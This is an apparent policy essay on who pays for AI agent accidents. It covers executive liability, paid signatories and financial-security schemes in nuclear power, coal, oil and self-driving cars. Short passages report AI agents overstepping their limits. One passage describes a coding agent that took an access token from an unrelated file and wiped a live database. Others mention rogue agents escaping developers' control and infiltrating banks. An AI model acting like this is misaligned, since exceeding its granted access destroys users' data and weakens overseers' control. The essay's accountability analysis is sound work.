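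A bigger difference is that bank failures were common in the 1870s and 1930s, whereas AI catastrophes may be very unlikely in any one year. Suppose a chief executive owns 1 per cent of a $1.5 trillion company and has pledged her other $50 million to victims. Releasing a model three months early would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a trillion-dollar accident that would wipe out the company. The early release would cost her an expected $15 million through her shares, and the pledge would add only $50,000 to that.

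The chief executive's pledge would do more to prevent smaller, more likely accidents than the catastrophes that people most want to prevent. If an early release added a 5 per cent chance of a $100 million accident, the company could pay easily and its share price might hardly move. But if victims could also claim up to $50 million from the chief executive, her own expected loss would be $2.5 million. Her pledge would do more against catastrophes if she had already sold her shares, or if she feared ruin or prison more than the odds alone would justify.

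### Can an AI chief executive be personally liable?

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported growing concern in the insurance industry that executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei might have to answer for what their models do. According to 金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars after agents had escaped their developers' control. Insurance executives said people might sue the companies' leaders and insurers might have to pay under directors' and officers' policies. No court appears to have held an AI chief executive liable for an agent's actions.

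Directors' and officers' insurance pays for executives' legal defence and for many settlements, and the company usually buys it, so it removes much of the personal threat. In 2021 Boeing's directors settled a shareholders' lawsuit over their oversight of the 737 Max, after two of the planes crashed and killed 346 people. Insurers paid the whole $237.5 million, which went to Boeing rather than to the victims' families.

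These policies usually exclude claims for physical injury and property damage, and they stop paying once a court finds that an executive committed deliberate fraud. They may also become more expensive. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors about the rising cost of its insurance. If insurers charged reckless companies more, boards would have a reason to restrain their executives, but the executives themselves would still not pay.

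Politicians have proposed harsher measures. In October 2026, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would punish building artificial superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison (Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). This second bill would be a ban rather than a guarantee, because it would punish building the system whether or not it hurts anyone.

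The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Arizona may test criminal liability. In November it opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks" by rogue agents (Thomas, 2026, *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents*).

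Giorgos Tsetis, who has invested in Anthropic and xAI, also wants AI leaders to be personally liable. He co-founded the hair supplement company Nutrafol, and says that his own legal responsibility for its products kept him awake at night and made him look for risks that weren't on any checklist. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he calls for consequences for leaders who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems. He points out that several AI leaders signed an accord at the White House in September, promising internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight, but that it is voluntary.

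One founder's memory of his own caution is weak evidence, and hair supplements rarely endanger strangers. Tsetis's focus on what leaders know could also give executives a reason to avoid learning about dangers, since they would be punished only for the ones they knew about. Under the old rule for dogs, a developer could similarly reduce its liability by testing less.

American food and drug law avoids this by basing liability on what an executive had the power to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the government prosecuted John Park, president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court restored his conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation, but it accepted that an executive who was "powerless" to do so would have a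 defence. Park was fined only $250, but executives in later food cases have gone to jail.

A private contract can't send an executive to prison for breaking a promise, so lawmakers would have to create that penalty. Congress did this for company accounts in 2002, and a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report now faces up to 20 years in prison. A similar law for AI could require chief executives to certify facts they can check, such as whether the company can halt every copy of the AI on its servers within an hour.

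### Taking responsibility without being at fault

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem of blame in a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*. People normally hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible because they could predict and control what the machine did. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways its maker couldn't predict and its user never chose. One of his examples was a lift controller that learns from the traffic in its building. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

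The law closes part of this gap by attributing an agent's acts to the people or companies behind it, as *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* explains, citing the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin. A victim then knows whom to sue, but the attribution doesn't show that the defendant deserves blame.

Some philosophers think people can take on responsibility for things that weren't their fault. Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own. Most people would think less of the driver if he shrugged and said he had been driving carefully. Susan Wolf, in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), describes an unnamed virtue, a readiness to answer for the consequences of one's actions beyond what strict fairness requires. She compares it to generosity. If she is right, victims could admire a chief executive who took responsibility for an accident,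 but they might have no right to insist on it.

David Enoch goes further in a 2012 article on taking responsibility. He argues that a person can become responsible by choosing to be, much as promising creates an obligation, and that morality sometimes requires this choice. A parent might have to take responsibility for what a child has done. But Enoch limits the idea to matters close to a person's own agency, in what he calls its "penumbra". A chief executive who approved a model's release is clearly close enough, but a stranger whom the company pays to sign a form probably isn't.

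Neither account makes the guarantor guilty. Suppose someone accepts the blame in January for whatever an agent does that year, and the agent causes harm in August although everybody was careful. The signature can oblige the guarantor to explain, apologise, pay and perhaps resign, but it doesn't mean they were careless. Treating them as guilty would punish an innocent person and might also let a careless engineer escape attention.

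It would be fair to blame a guarantor for making a promise without good reason. A chief executive who promises that the company can halt its agents within an hour, without ever asking anyone to test this, does something wrong when she signs, even if no harm follows.

In *Just Strict Liability* (2022), the law professor Cristina Carmody Tilley argues that the decision to use a machine can itself be a wrong. She says people owe each other human care, which involves noticing others, understanding their situation and adjusting in time to avoid hurting them. Someone who hands this work to a machine that can't do it has wronged whoever gets hurt, even if the machine is efficient and rarely fails. A driver whose car only assists with steering keeps control, so Tilley would make him pay only for injuries he causes through carelessness. She would make someone who sends out a driverless car pay for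 any injury it causes, because that person has given up control.

Tilley's theory explains why a careful developer could still owe victims more than sympathy. It is strongest for dynamite, one of her own examples, which can't react if a child wanders too close. An AI agent in 2026 can often notice that it is about to harm someone and stop, so it is less obvious that using one shows a lack of care. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the difficult cases arise when delegation turns into loss of control, and that existing law can deal with many of the mistakes before that. Both views direct blame towards whoever gave the agent its freedom, who may not be the person who signed the guarantee.

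### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation and the company that designed it. In one of her examples, the Three Mile Island accident, many people blamed the nuclear plant's operators. But a light on their control panel had gone out when the system sent a signal to close a valve, even though the valve had stuck open.

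When an autonomous machine causes harm, the blame can fall on an individual rather than the company. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's own emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid erratic stops. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

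The driver was partly at fault, since watching the road was her job. But she had no say in how the software classified pedestrians or when the car would brake, and people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs their help. A company could use a guarantee to create the same situation on purpose, by picking a junior manager to "own" each agent, giving them no power to change it, and dismissing them after an accident. Victims would have a named person to blame, while the people who set the budget and the release date would keep their jobs.

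### Three people who might sign

A personal promise is more than a formality if the guarantor can change what happens and knows enough to tell when to intervene. This table shows what that would require of three possible guarantors.

| Guarantor | Control needed | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of a developer | Authority to delay a release and halt the company's own copies, even if investors object | Test failures and escapes, reported directly by the people who find them |
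| Paid signatory | A veto that the company can't override or punish | The same reports, and the skill to judge them |
| User who runs an agent overnight | The power to limit what the agent can spend, delete and log into | What the agent can reach, and which failures its developer already knows about |

The chief executive usually has enough authority before a model is released. She is less likely to have enough knowledge, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and her control shrinks once other people hold copies. It would still be fair to hold her responsible for releasing the model, since she could have refused. The promise should cover what happens when she leaves, because a model released in 2027 might cause harm in 2030 under someone else. She could remain answerable for the release, while her successor answers for the decision to keep running the model.

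Suppose the developer instead pays a retired engineer $200,000 a year to sign the guarantee. He has $1 million in savings, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would take all of it. His expected loss is $10,000 a year, so he profits from signing everything without reading it, and profits more if the company agrees to reimburse him. He might also lose the job if he refused to sign. His name would add almost nothing to deterrence, and blaming him would mostly protect the people who hired him.

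A paid signatory can be useful if the law gives the job real power. In the European Union, a manufacturer can't sell a batch of medicine until a "qualified person" has certified it. This person must have relevant training and can face disciplinary action for neglecting the duty. An AI developer could employ someone similar and pay them the same whether they approve or reject a model. But the comparison has limits, because nobody can test how an agent will behave next year as reliably as a chemist can test a sample of tablets against a known standard.

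The user has the least knowledge but often controls the agent's permissions. At the firm PocketOS, a coding agent was supposed to be working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, it took an access token, which works like a password, from a file unrelated to its task and wiped the storage that held the live database. Brinsa thinks responsibility should follow the people who gave the instructions and granted the authority. That is fair to a user who knowingly left the token within reach, but harsher on one who didn't know the agent would search other files for it.

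Asking the user to approve every step wouldn't solve this. An agent that acts once every two seconds takes 14,400 actions in an eight-hour night, and checking each one for ten seconds would take 40 hours. The user can more honestly promise to keep the live database's passwords out of the agent's reach, store backups elsewhere and cap its spending at $500. If the developer's terms instead made the user answer for everything the agent did overnight, the user would take the blame for actions they had little control over.

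## How well have bonds worked in other dangerous industries?

Before starting up an American nuclear plant, the owner must show the government where the money to pay for accidents would come from. Lawyers call this financial security. It can be insurance, a bond, a deposit or a tested guarantee, and the law requires it before a dangerous activity may begin. Regulators have long required it in nuclear power, coal mining and oil, and more recently for self-driving cars. Some of these schemes have paid victims promptly, while others turned out to have almost no money behind them.

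### Every reactor pays for one accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides two layers of compensation for injuries and property damage from nuclear accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts. Each site's owner buys $500 million of private liability insurance, for an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay nothing towards this second layer before an accident.

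If an accident at a nuclear plant in Ohio caused $3 billion of harm, the plant's insurers would pay the first $500 million and the reactor owners would split the other $2.5 billion, or about $26 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors in other states would owe about $526 million for an accident it had no part in. It therefore has a reason to care how other owners run their reactors, just as members of a medieval tithing had a reason to care how their neighbours behaved.

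At most, the two layers and a 5 per cent surcharge would raise just over $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need more help. The money would arrive slowly, because federal rules limit each reactor's payments to about $25 million a year. In 2016 Japan's government put the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at roughly $190 billion, including work on the ruined plant.

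The amounts have risen since 1957. Private insurers would then cover only $60 million, so the government promised another $500 million, which Congress later replaced with the shared payments. The statute, as published by OpenJurist, sets the first layer for large reactors at the most liability insurance that private companies will sell. According to the American Nuclear Society, that layer rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, and regulators adjust the second layer for inflation every five years.

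The largest test so far came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, insurers had paid about $71 million, including legal costs. Other reactor owners have never had to contribute to a claim.

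The insurance worked well for the neighbours, but it didn't cover the damaged reactor, which cost about $1 billion to clean up. The NRC now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for their own sites.

It is harder to tell whether the shared bill makes reactors safer. After Three Mile Island, reactor owners founded an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance. But they risked only $5 million per reactor under the scheme at the time, so fear of stricter regulation was probably the stronger motive.

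### Coal companies that vouched for themselves

A company that strip-mines coal must later refill the pit, reshape the ground and replant it. A 1977 federal law also requires the company to provide financial security before it digs, enough for the regulator to finish the work if the company doesn't. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, found that regulators held about $10.2 billion in this security in 2017, roughly three-quarters of it in bonds from surety companies.

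The law also let states accept a "self-bond", the company's own promise to pay. This was much like the freight company's promise, except that a company using a self-bond had to pass a financial test. An "A" credit rating or a net worth of $10 million could satisfy part of the test, and a company's self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its net worth in the United States.

The three largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. *Now is the time to end self-bonding* (Cohn, 2018), a report for the Western Organization of Resource Councils (WORC), which campaigned against the practice, puts their combined self-bonds at about $2.3 billion.

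Arch and Peabody had kept their self-bonds partly by having subsidiaries sign them. Regulators looked at the subsidiaries' accounts and didn't have to consider the parents'. But the parents had pledged these subsidiaries as collateral for their own debts, so the parents and subsidiaries went bankrupt together.

Wyoming saw the danger early but could do little about it. In 2015 it ordered Alpha to replace a $411 million self-bond with real security. A healthy company could have done so easily, but Alpha was running out of cash, and it cited orders like this one when it filed for bankruptcy. Closing the mines would have ended the income that might pay for restoring them, so Wyoming let Alpha keep mining without valid security. In return, the state accepted a promise that it would be paid $61 million ahead of other creditors if the company was liquidated, about 15 cents per dollar of the self-bond.

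Peabody Energy (2016) announced a similar bargain, which gave Wyoming, New Mexico and Indiana first claim on up to $200 million when its self-bonds totalled $1.14 billion. Wyoming Public Media's *Peabody Reaches Deal With Regulators On Outstanding Reclamation Obligations* (2016) reports that the company had told the bankruptcy court it couldn't keep its mines open if it had to secure the full amount. West Virginia, which had accepted many of Alpha's self-bonds, was in an equally weak position. The Sierra Club (2016), an environmental group that opposed the outcome, describes how Alpha's lenders moved its most valuable assets into a new company and left the old one with most of the liabilities.

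The states ended up much better off than these bargains suggest. All three companies survived, and as a condition of leaving bankruptcy they replaced about $2.4 billion of self-bonds with real security, according to WORC's *Coal Bankruptcy*. Most of that security came from surety companies, which asked Peabody for less collateral than its managers had expected. Cloud Peak, a competitor that had not gone bankrupt, also replaced its self-bonds, and had to deposit collateral worth only 15 per cent of the new bonds. So at least some coal companies could probably have afforded real bonds all along.

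No state had to find out how much it could have recovered from these self-bonds in a liquidation. The federal mining agency defended the practice by noting that no company then operating with self-bonds had shut down and forfeited them (Risk & Insurance's *Environmental Risk*). That is weak reassurance, since a company that had shut down would no longer be operating. Peabody had a better argument, which was that restoring its land would cost about $450 million, as its accounts stated, because it expected to do the work gradually with its own staff. Regulators instead assumed that outsiders would do the work after a sudden closure, which is the event a bond is supposed to cover.

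Macey and Salovaara (2019), in *Bankruptcy as Bailout*, calculate that four large coal companies did shed almost $5.2 billion of other environmental and retirement obligations between 2012 and 2017, often by moving them into a weak subsidiary and then separating from it. Peabody's bankruptcy left one such subsidiary, Gold Fields, with about $6 million in assets and almost $13 billion in claims against it, at least $745 million of them environmental. Macey and Salovaara conclude that giving regulators priority over other creditors isn't enough, because priority is worthless if someone has already stripped the company of its assets.

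Even where regulators collect on a bond, the money sometimes runs short. GAO counted more than 450 cases between 2007 and 2016 in which coal operators forfeited their security. The security covered the cost of restoring the land in 52 per cent of cases and fell short in 22 per cent. In the rest, regulators didn't yet know whether it would be enough. One cause of the shortfalls was unplanned water pollution. Regulators cannot approve a mine if they expect it to pollute water for years after mining ends, so the original bond never includes money to treat such pollution.

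GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonds. Federal regulators had already begun to tighten the rules in 2016, but they had not taken their plan any further by late 2020, according to *Reclamation of Coal Mining Operations* (Larson, 2020).

### Texas makes small oil companies buy a bond

Old oil wells can leak brine and methane until someone plugs them with cement. Plugging brings in no revenue, so an owner with few assets may prefer to go out of business and leave the well to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to back its obligations with a bond or similar security. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the change to study what happens when companies can't escape these costs as easily through bankruptcy.

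Texas operators renew their licences once a year, in a month that the state assigns, and each needed a bond at its first renewal from March 2002 onwards. Two similar companies could therefore face the requirement eleven months apart only because their renewal dates differed. Boomhower used this variation to compare companies before and after their deadlines, and checked that renewing a licence in other years had no measurable effect on small companies' output.

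Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that small companies left the industry in large numbers and big ones hardly noticed.

| Companies | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year it took effect | Left in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

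The low figures for the following year suggest that some of the companies the rule drove out would have left soon anyway. The smallest companies had good reason to leave, because the standard bond for an operator with up to ten wells was $25,000, and a fifth of all operators took in less than about $27,000 a year.

Departing companies also left the state fewer unplugged wells, about three a month after the rule compared with about 16 before. Violations of the state's rules fell by about 23 per cent. Small companies that stayed produced roughly 5 per cent less oil and gas once they had a bond. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set their prices partly by a driller's safety record, and the drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Much of their production passed to larger companies that broke fewer rules.

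The evidence on abandoned wells is weaker than the evidence on departures because it comes mainly from comparing the years before and after the rule. Oil prices rose after 2002, which gave owners another reason to sell old wells rather than abandon them. But the improvement was concentrated among small companies, as one would expect if the bond caused it.

The Texas bond works much less well as a source of money. Its size depends on how many wells a company has, as Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* explains, and the standard bond for 100 or more wells is $250,000. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The bond for a company with 100 wells would therefore cover at most an eighth of the typical cost of plugging them all. Marketplace's *Texas bill aims to prevent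 more orphan wells* (2025) reports that taxpayers still pay when an operator collapses.

Large companies can also pass on the duty to plug their wells by selling individual wells, a manoeuvre similar to the one the coal companies used. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) finds that American wells earning little revenue are especially likely to be sold, often to companies with lower revenues than the seller. These wells produce about as much as similar wells that are not sold, but their new owners are less likely to plug them.

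New Mexico has responded to both weaknesses. It now requires $150,000 of security for each well at high risk of abandonment and has made it harder for poorly funded companies to buy ageing wells, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). A company with 100 such high-risk wells would need $15 million, 60 times the standard bond in Texas.

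### Oil spills and the company that could afford one

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Most ships over 300 gross tons now need a certificate of financial responsibility from the Coast Guard to use American waters. To get one, a shipowner usually finds a guarantor, such as an insurer, that promises to pay for a spill up to the ship's liability limit. Under the limits the Coast Guard set in 2023, a double-hulled tanker of 100,000 gross tons needs about $250 million of cover.

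The Act lets victims claim directly from the guarantor. An ordinary insurer can refuse to pay if, for example, the customer has missed a premium, but a guarantor under the Act can't use that excuse against a victim. It can still rely on the shipowner's own legal defences, or show that the shipowner caused the spill through wilful misconduct. The direct claim solves the problem Johnson & Johnson's claimants had, because the company and its backer can't bargain away a right that belongs to the victims.

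The mutual associations that insure most of the world's shipping disliked these terms and refused to act as guarantors. Shipowners warned that tankers would stop coming to American ports when the rule began to apply to them in December 1994. Specialist companies offered the guarantees instead, and tankers kept delivering oil. A regulator can apparently create a market for guarantees by requiring them, at least when insurers already know the risk well.

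In 2010, a company responsible for an oil spill from an offshore well owed the full cost of removing the oil, but no more than $75 million for economic losses and other damage unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. Regulators could require a company to prove it had funds available, but only up to $150 million.

On 20 April that year, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a leak that lasted 87 days. The rig was drilling for BP, which waived the $75 million cap and agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims and other costs. By 2018 BP estimated the total cost at about $65 billion, including the cleanup and penalties, to which the cap had never applied. Its partner Anadarko contributed $4 billion.

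BP paid because it was rich, wanted to keep drilling in the United States, and was under heavy pressure from the White House. It also had reason to think the liability cap wouldn't protect it, and in 2014 a federal judge found it grossly negligent. The required security had almost nothing to do with BP's decision to pay. A company with $1 billion in assets might have faced the same pressure and gone bankrupt. Deepwater Horizon is therefore encouraging evidence about very wealthy companies, but it provides little support for small bonds.

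Congress set the $75 million cap in 1990, and nobody raised it until 2014. It rose again in 2023 to about $168 million, which is tiny compared with the damage from a blowout like BP's.

### California's $5 million for self-driving cars

The closest existing example of a bond for an autonomous machine is in California. A company that wants to test self-driving cars on the state's public roads must first show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. The same amount applies when the company moves from testing to carrying the public. Human motorists need only $60,000 of cover for all the injuries in one crash. But the company's $5 million is a total that stays the same however many cars it runs.

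A single injury can cost more than that sum. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise could pay because General Motors backed it, but a startup with only its $5 million policy might have left part of her claim unpaid.

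Losing permission to drive hurt Cruise much more than losing any bond could have. California suspended its driverless permits within weeks, partly because, the state said, the company had misrepresented how safe its cars were. At the end of 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. A developer with a valuable product may therefore fear losing its licence more than losing its $5 million bond.

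The $5 million is reasonable for most individual crashes, since one car can hit only a limited number of people. But every car in a fleet may run the same version of the software. If a faulty update caused 200 crashes in one week, the $5 million would provide $25,000 for each.

### What made some of these bonds work

| Security | Who backs the promise | Compared with the harm | How the amount changes |
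|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability cover | Private insurers, then every reactor owner | More than 200 times what insurers paid after Three Mile Island, but a small part of a Fukushima | With the insurance market, and with inflation every five years |
| Coal self-bonds | The mining company or a related company | The full estimated cost, with no money behind it | At periodic reviews |
| Texas well bonds | Usually a surety or a bank | A small part of the cost of plugging | With the number of wells |
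| Offshore oil, in 2010 | Insurers or the oil company itself | Less than 1 per cent of Deepwater Horizon | The damages cap had not changed in 20 years |
| Self-driving cars in California | An insurer, a surety or the company itself | Enough for most single crashes | It is a fixed sum |

Requiring a backer with its own money at risk seems to help even when the bond is too small to cover the damage. Texas never collected enough to plug its wells, but companies that couldn't find a backer had to leave the industry, and they were often the ones most likely to cause damage. The coal self-bonds were nominally far larger but excluded almost no one, because each company that wanted to mine backed itself.

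An outside backer screens its customers only if it does work such as inspecting them, charging the risky ones more and refusing the worst, as Trout describes. An insurer that sold AI cover based on a short questionnaire would screen nobody. The backer also has to stay solvent after an accident. GAO found that regulators sometimes struggled to judge whether a surety company was financially sound, and a surety that had backed a whole declining industry could fail along with it.

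A small bond can help screen companies, but compensating victims takes a large one. The nuclear scheme reaches $16 billion because it spreads the liability across 95 reactors. In a similar scheme with only six companies, each would have to pledge $2.5 billion to raise the same second layer. An accident that scared customers away from all six would also weaken every company just as its payment fell due.

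Regulators also need to raise the bond amount while the company can still pay. In 2014, Utah recalculated the cost of restoring one coal mine and asked the operator for $195,000 on top of the $445,000 the state already held. The operator had gone bankrupt the year before and never provided the money. Many coal regulators review their bonds at least every two and a half years, and sooner if the mining plan changes in a way that affects the cost. Reviews prompted by changes would suit AI better than a fixed schedule, since a developer can retrain an agent or give it access to bank accounts between scheduled reviews. A bond could require a new calculation before either change took effect.

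Finally, a bond works only if someone can estimate the harm in advance and repair it afterwards. Engineers know roughly what it costs to plug a well, and once they have plugged it properly, most of the danger is over. Some of the work after an AI accident is similar. In the freight company's case, an engineer could have estimated the cost of tracing the agent's copies, cancelling their passwords and rebuilding the ports' booking records from backups. A surety could have written a bond for that work and checked each January that the backups existed. But nobody could have reliably estimated the cost of the spoiled cargo and idle factories, which made up most of the $2 billion.

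## What has been proposed for frontier AI developers, and how much would it cover?

Insurers have the same difficulty as a surety asked to back the freight company, because nobody can reliably estimate what an AI accident would cost. More than 60 American insurers filed to exclude AI from their policies in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the think tank CSIS. By April, state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several other ways to pay for AI accidents.

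### What insurers will sell

Some exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could lose its cover because the person suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

Older policies may still pay for AI accidents because nobody thought to exclude them. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it accounts for most of insurers' exposure to AI agents. The freight company might have silent cover this year and lose it at the next renewal. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, confirmed in July that it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

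A few specialists sell AI cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million, provided the customer passes an audit against a safety standard, with outside tests every quarter. A $50 million policy would have raised the freight company's payments from 1 cent to 3.5 cents for each dollar its victims lost.

These limits are low partly because one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim this year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will almost never see more than 25, so it needs about $250 million in reserve. If instead all the businesses use the same model, which fails either for everyone or for no one, the average cost is still $100 million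 a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion in reserve. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments.

Frontier developers need far more cover than their customers do. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Sellers reports that its insurance didn't cover the full amount. Anthropic's prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, like the one the freight company gave. Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

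Some experts expect the shortage to pass. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that such concerns will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to grow, as one did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Trout and colleagues think companies could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Many of them work for insurers or brokers, so they have an interest in the answer. Even if they are right, cover on that scale would pay for an accident like the freight company's but only a small part of a trillion-dollar one.

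### Liability with nothing set aside

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, but it wouldn't require them to post a bond, buy insurance or pay into a fund. Victims would have to win in court or negotiate a settlement, and they would bear any losses the developers couldn't pay for.

The bill could still have helped the victims of the freight company's agent. It treats a significant disruption of critical infrastructure as a catastrophe, and the trouble at the ports might well qualify. If a frontier developer had trained the agent's model, the ports could sue that developer without proving carelessness. The factories could argue that their lost income counts too, because this part of the definition isn't limited to physical damage. The freight company would owe nothing under the bill, which exempts businesses that only use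 a model, but its written promise would still bind it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is locked inside a developer's labs, and that no insurer could cover the losses from the worst failures. The second point is a good reason not to require insurance for the whole loss, but it doesn't explain why the bill requires none.

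One clause might even make insurance harder to use. The bill cancels any contract term that requires anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer, in order to stop developers from shifting their liability to customers. Read literally, that includes an insurer's promise to cover a developer's liability. The institute presumably didn't intend this, and a state adopting the bill could add an exception for insurers. A surety's promise to pay victims directly might survive without an exception, because it wouldn't indemnify the developer.

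### Damages for a near miss

A lawsuit can't make a developer pay in full for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, or pay anything for one that kills everyone. The law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposed in 2024 that when an AI causes a small harm linked to the risk of an uninsurable one, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk.

Suppose a system has a 0.1 per cent chance this year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 10 per cent chance of a near miss that does $50 million of damage. If the developer could never pay for the catastrophe, the court would have to charge it for that expected loss when a near miss happened. Because the chance of a near miss is only 10 per cent, the extra charge would have to be $10 billion, or 200 times the actual damage.

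American courts would probably refuse to award that much. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times the damage would be $450 million, less than a twentieth of what the calculation requires. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises the constitutional problem and adds that juries would have to guess how closely a small accident was related to a hypothetical disaster. A developer facing such guesses might consider legal defense a safer investment than engineering to prevent accidents.

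Near-miss damages also wouldn't build up a fund for the victims of a later catastrophe, because punitive damages usually go to the person who sued. If a jury had found that the attack on Hugging Face was a near miss, Hugging Face might have received a very large award. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, and California already accuses OpenAI of keeping most of its lost-control incidents from the public. Weil's proposal would therefore need strict reporting rules to work. Its main advantage is that the developer would pay while it still had money and its victims were still alive.

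### Compulsory insurance with a cap

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes requiring frontier developers to carry insurance for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but they could sue only the developer, whose liability would be capped. Trout would leave uninsurable losses to a separate government scheme.

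If the developer is the only possible defendant, insurers don't have to cover its suppliers and customers for the same accident. But those customers also have less reason to be careful. Without its written promise, the freight company could have installed its agent recklessly and owed the ports nothing. Trout and colleagues note that under such rules the developer can usually still try to recover money from others, which would restore some of the incentive to be careful.

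Trout argues that compulsory insurance would also counteract overconfidence. The developer furthest ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger, and it would have to pay a definite premium now instead of facing an uncertain bill later. Making insurance compulsory should also keep premiums down, because safe developers couldn't opt out and leave insurers with only the dangerous ones.

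The cap is harder to defend. Trout argues that premiums would be unaffordable without one, and that a developer's liability already ends in practice when its money runs out. The cap should therefore be well above what developers could pay alone. In 2024 Trout suggested that a cap far above $200 billion, for example, would reduce the amount of AI work without making it more careful. Anthropic's $266 billion now exceeds that figure, so a $200 billion cap could protect some of its money from victims' claims.

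Trout's claim about care also depends on how quickly safety spending stops being useful. In the earlier example of a trillion-dollar accident, a developer that stood to lose the full trillion spent more than three times as much on safety as one that stood to lose $200 billion, so a higher cap would have made the developer much more careful. Trout would be right if the first few hundred million dollars of safety spending removed most of the risk that money could remove.

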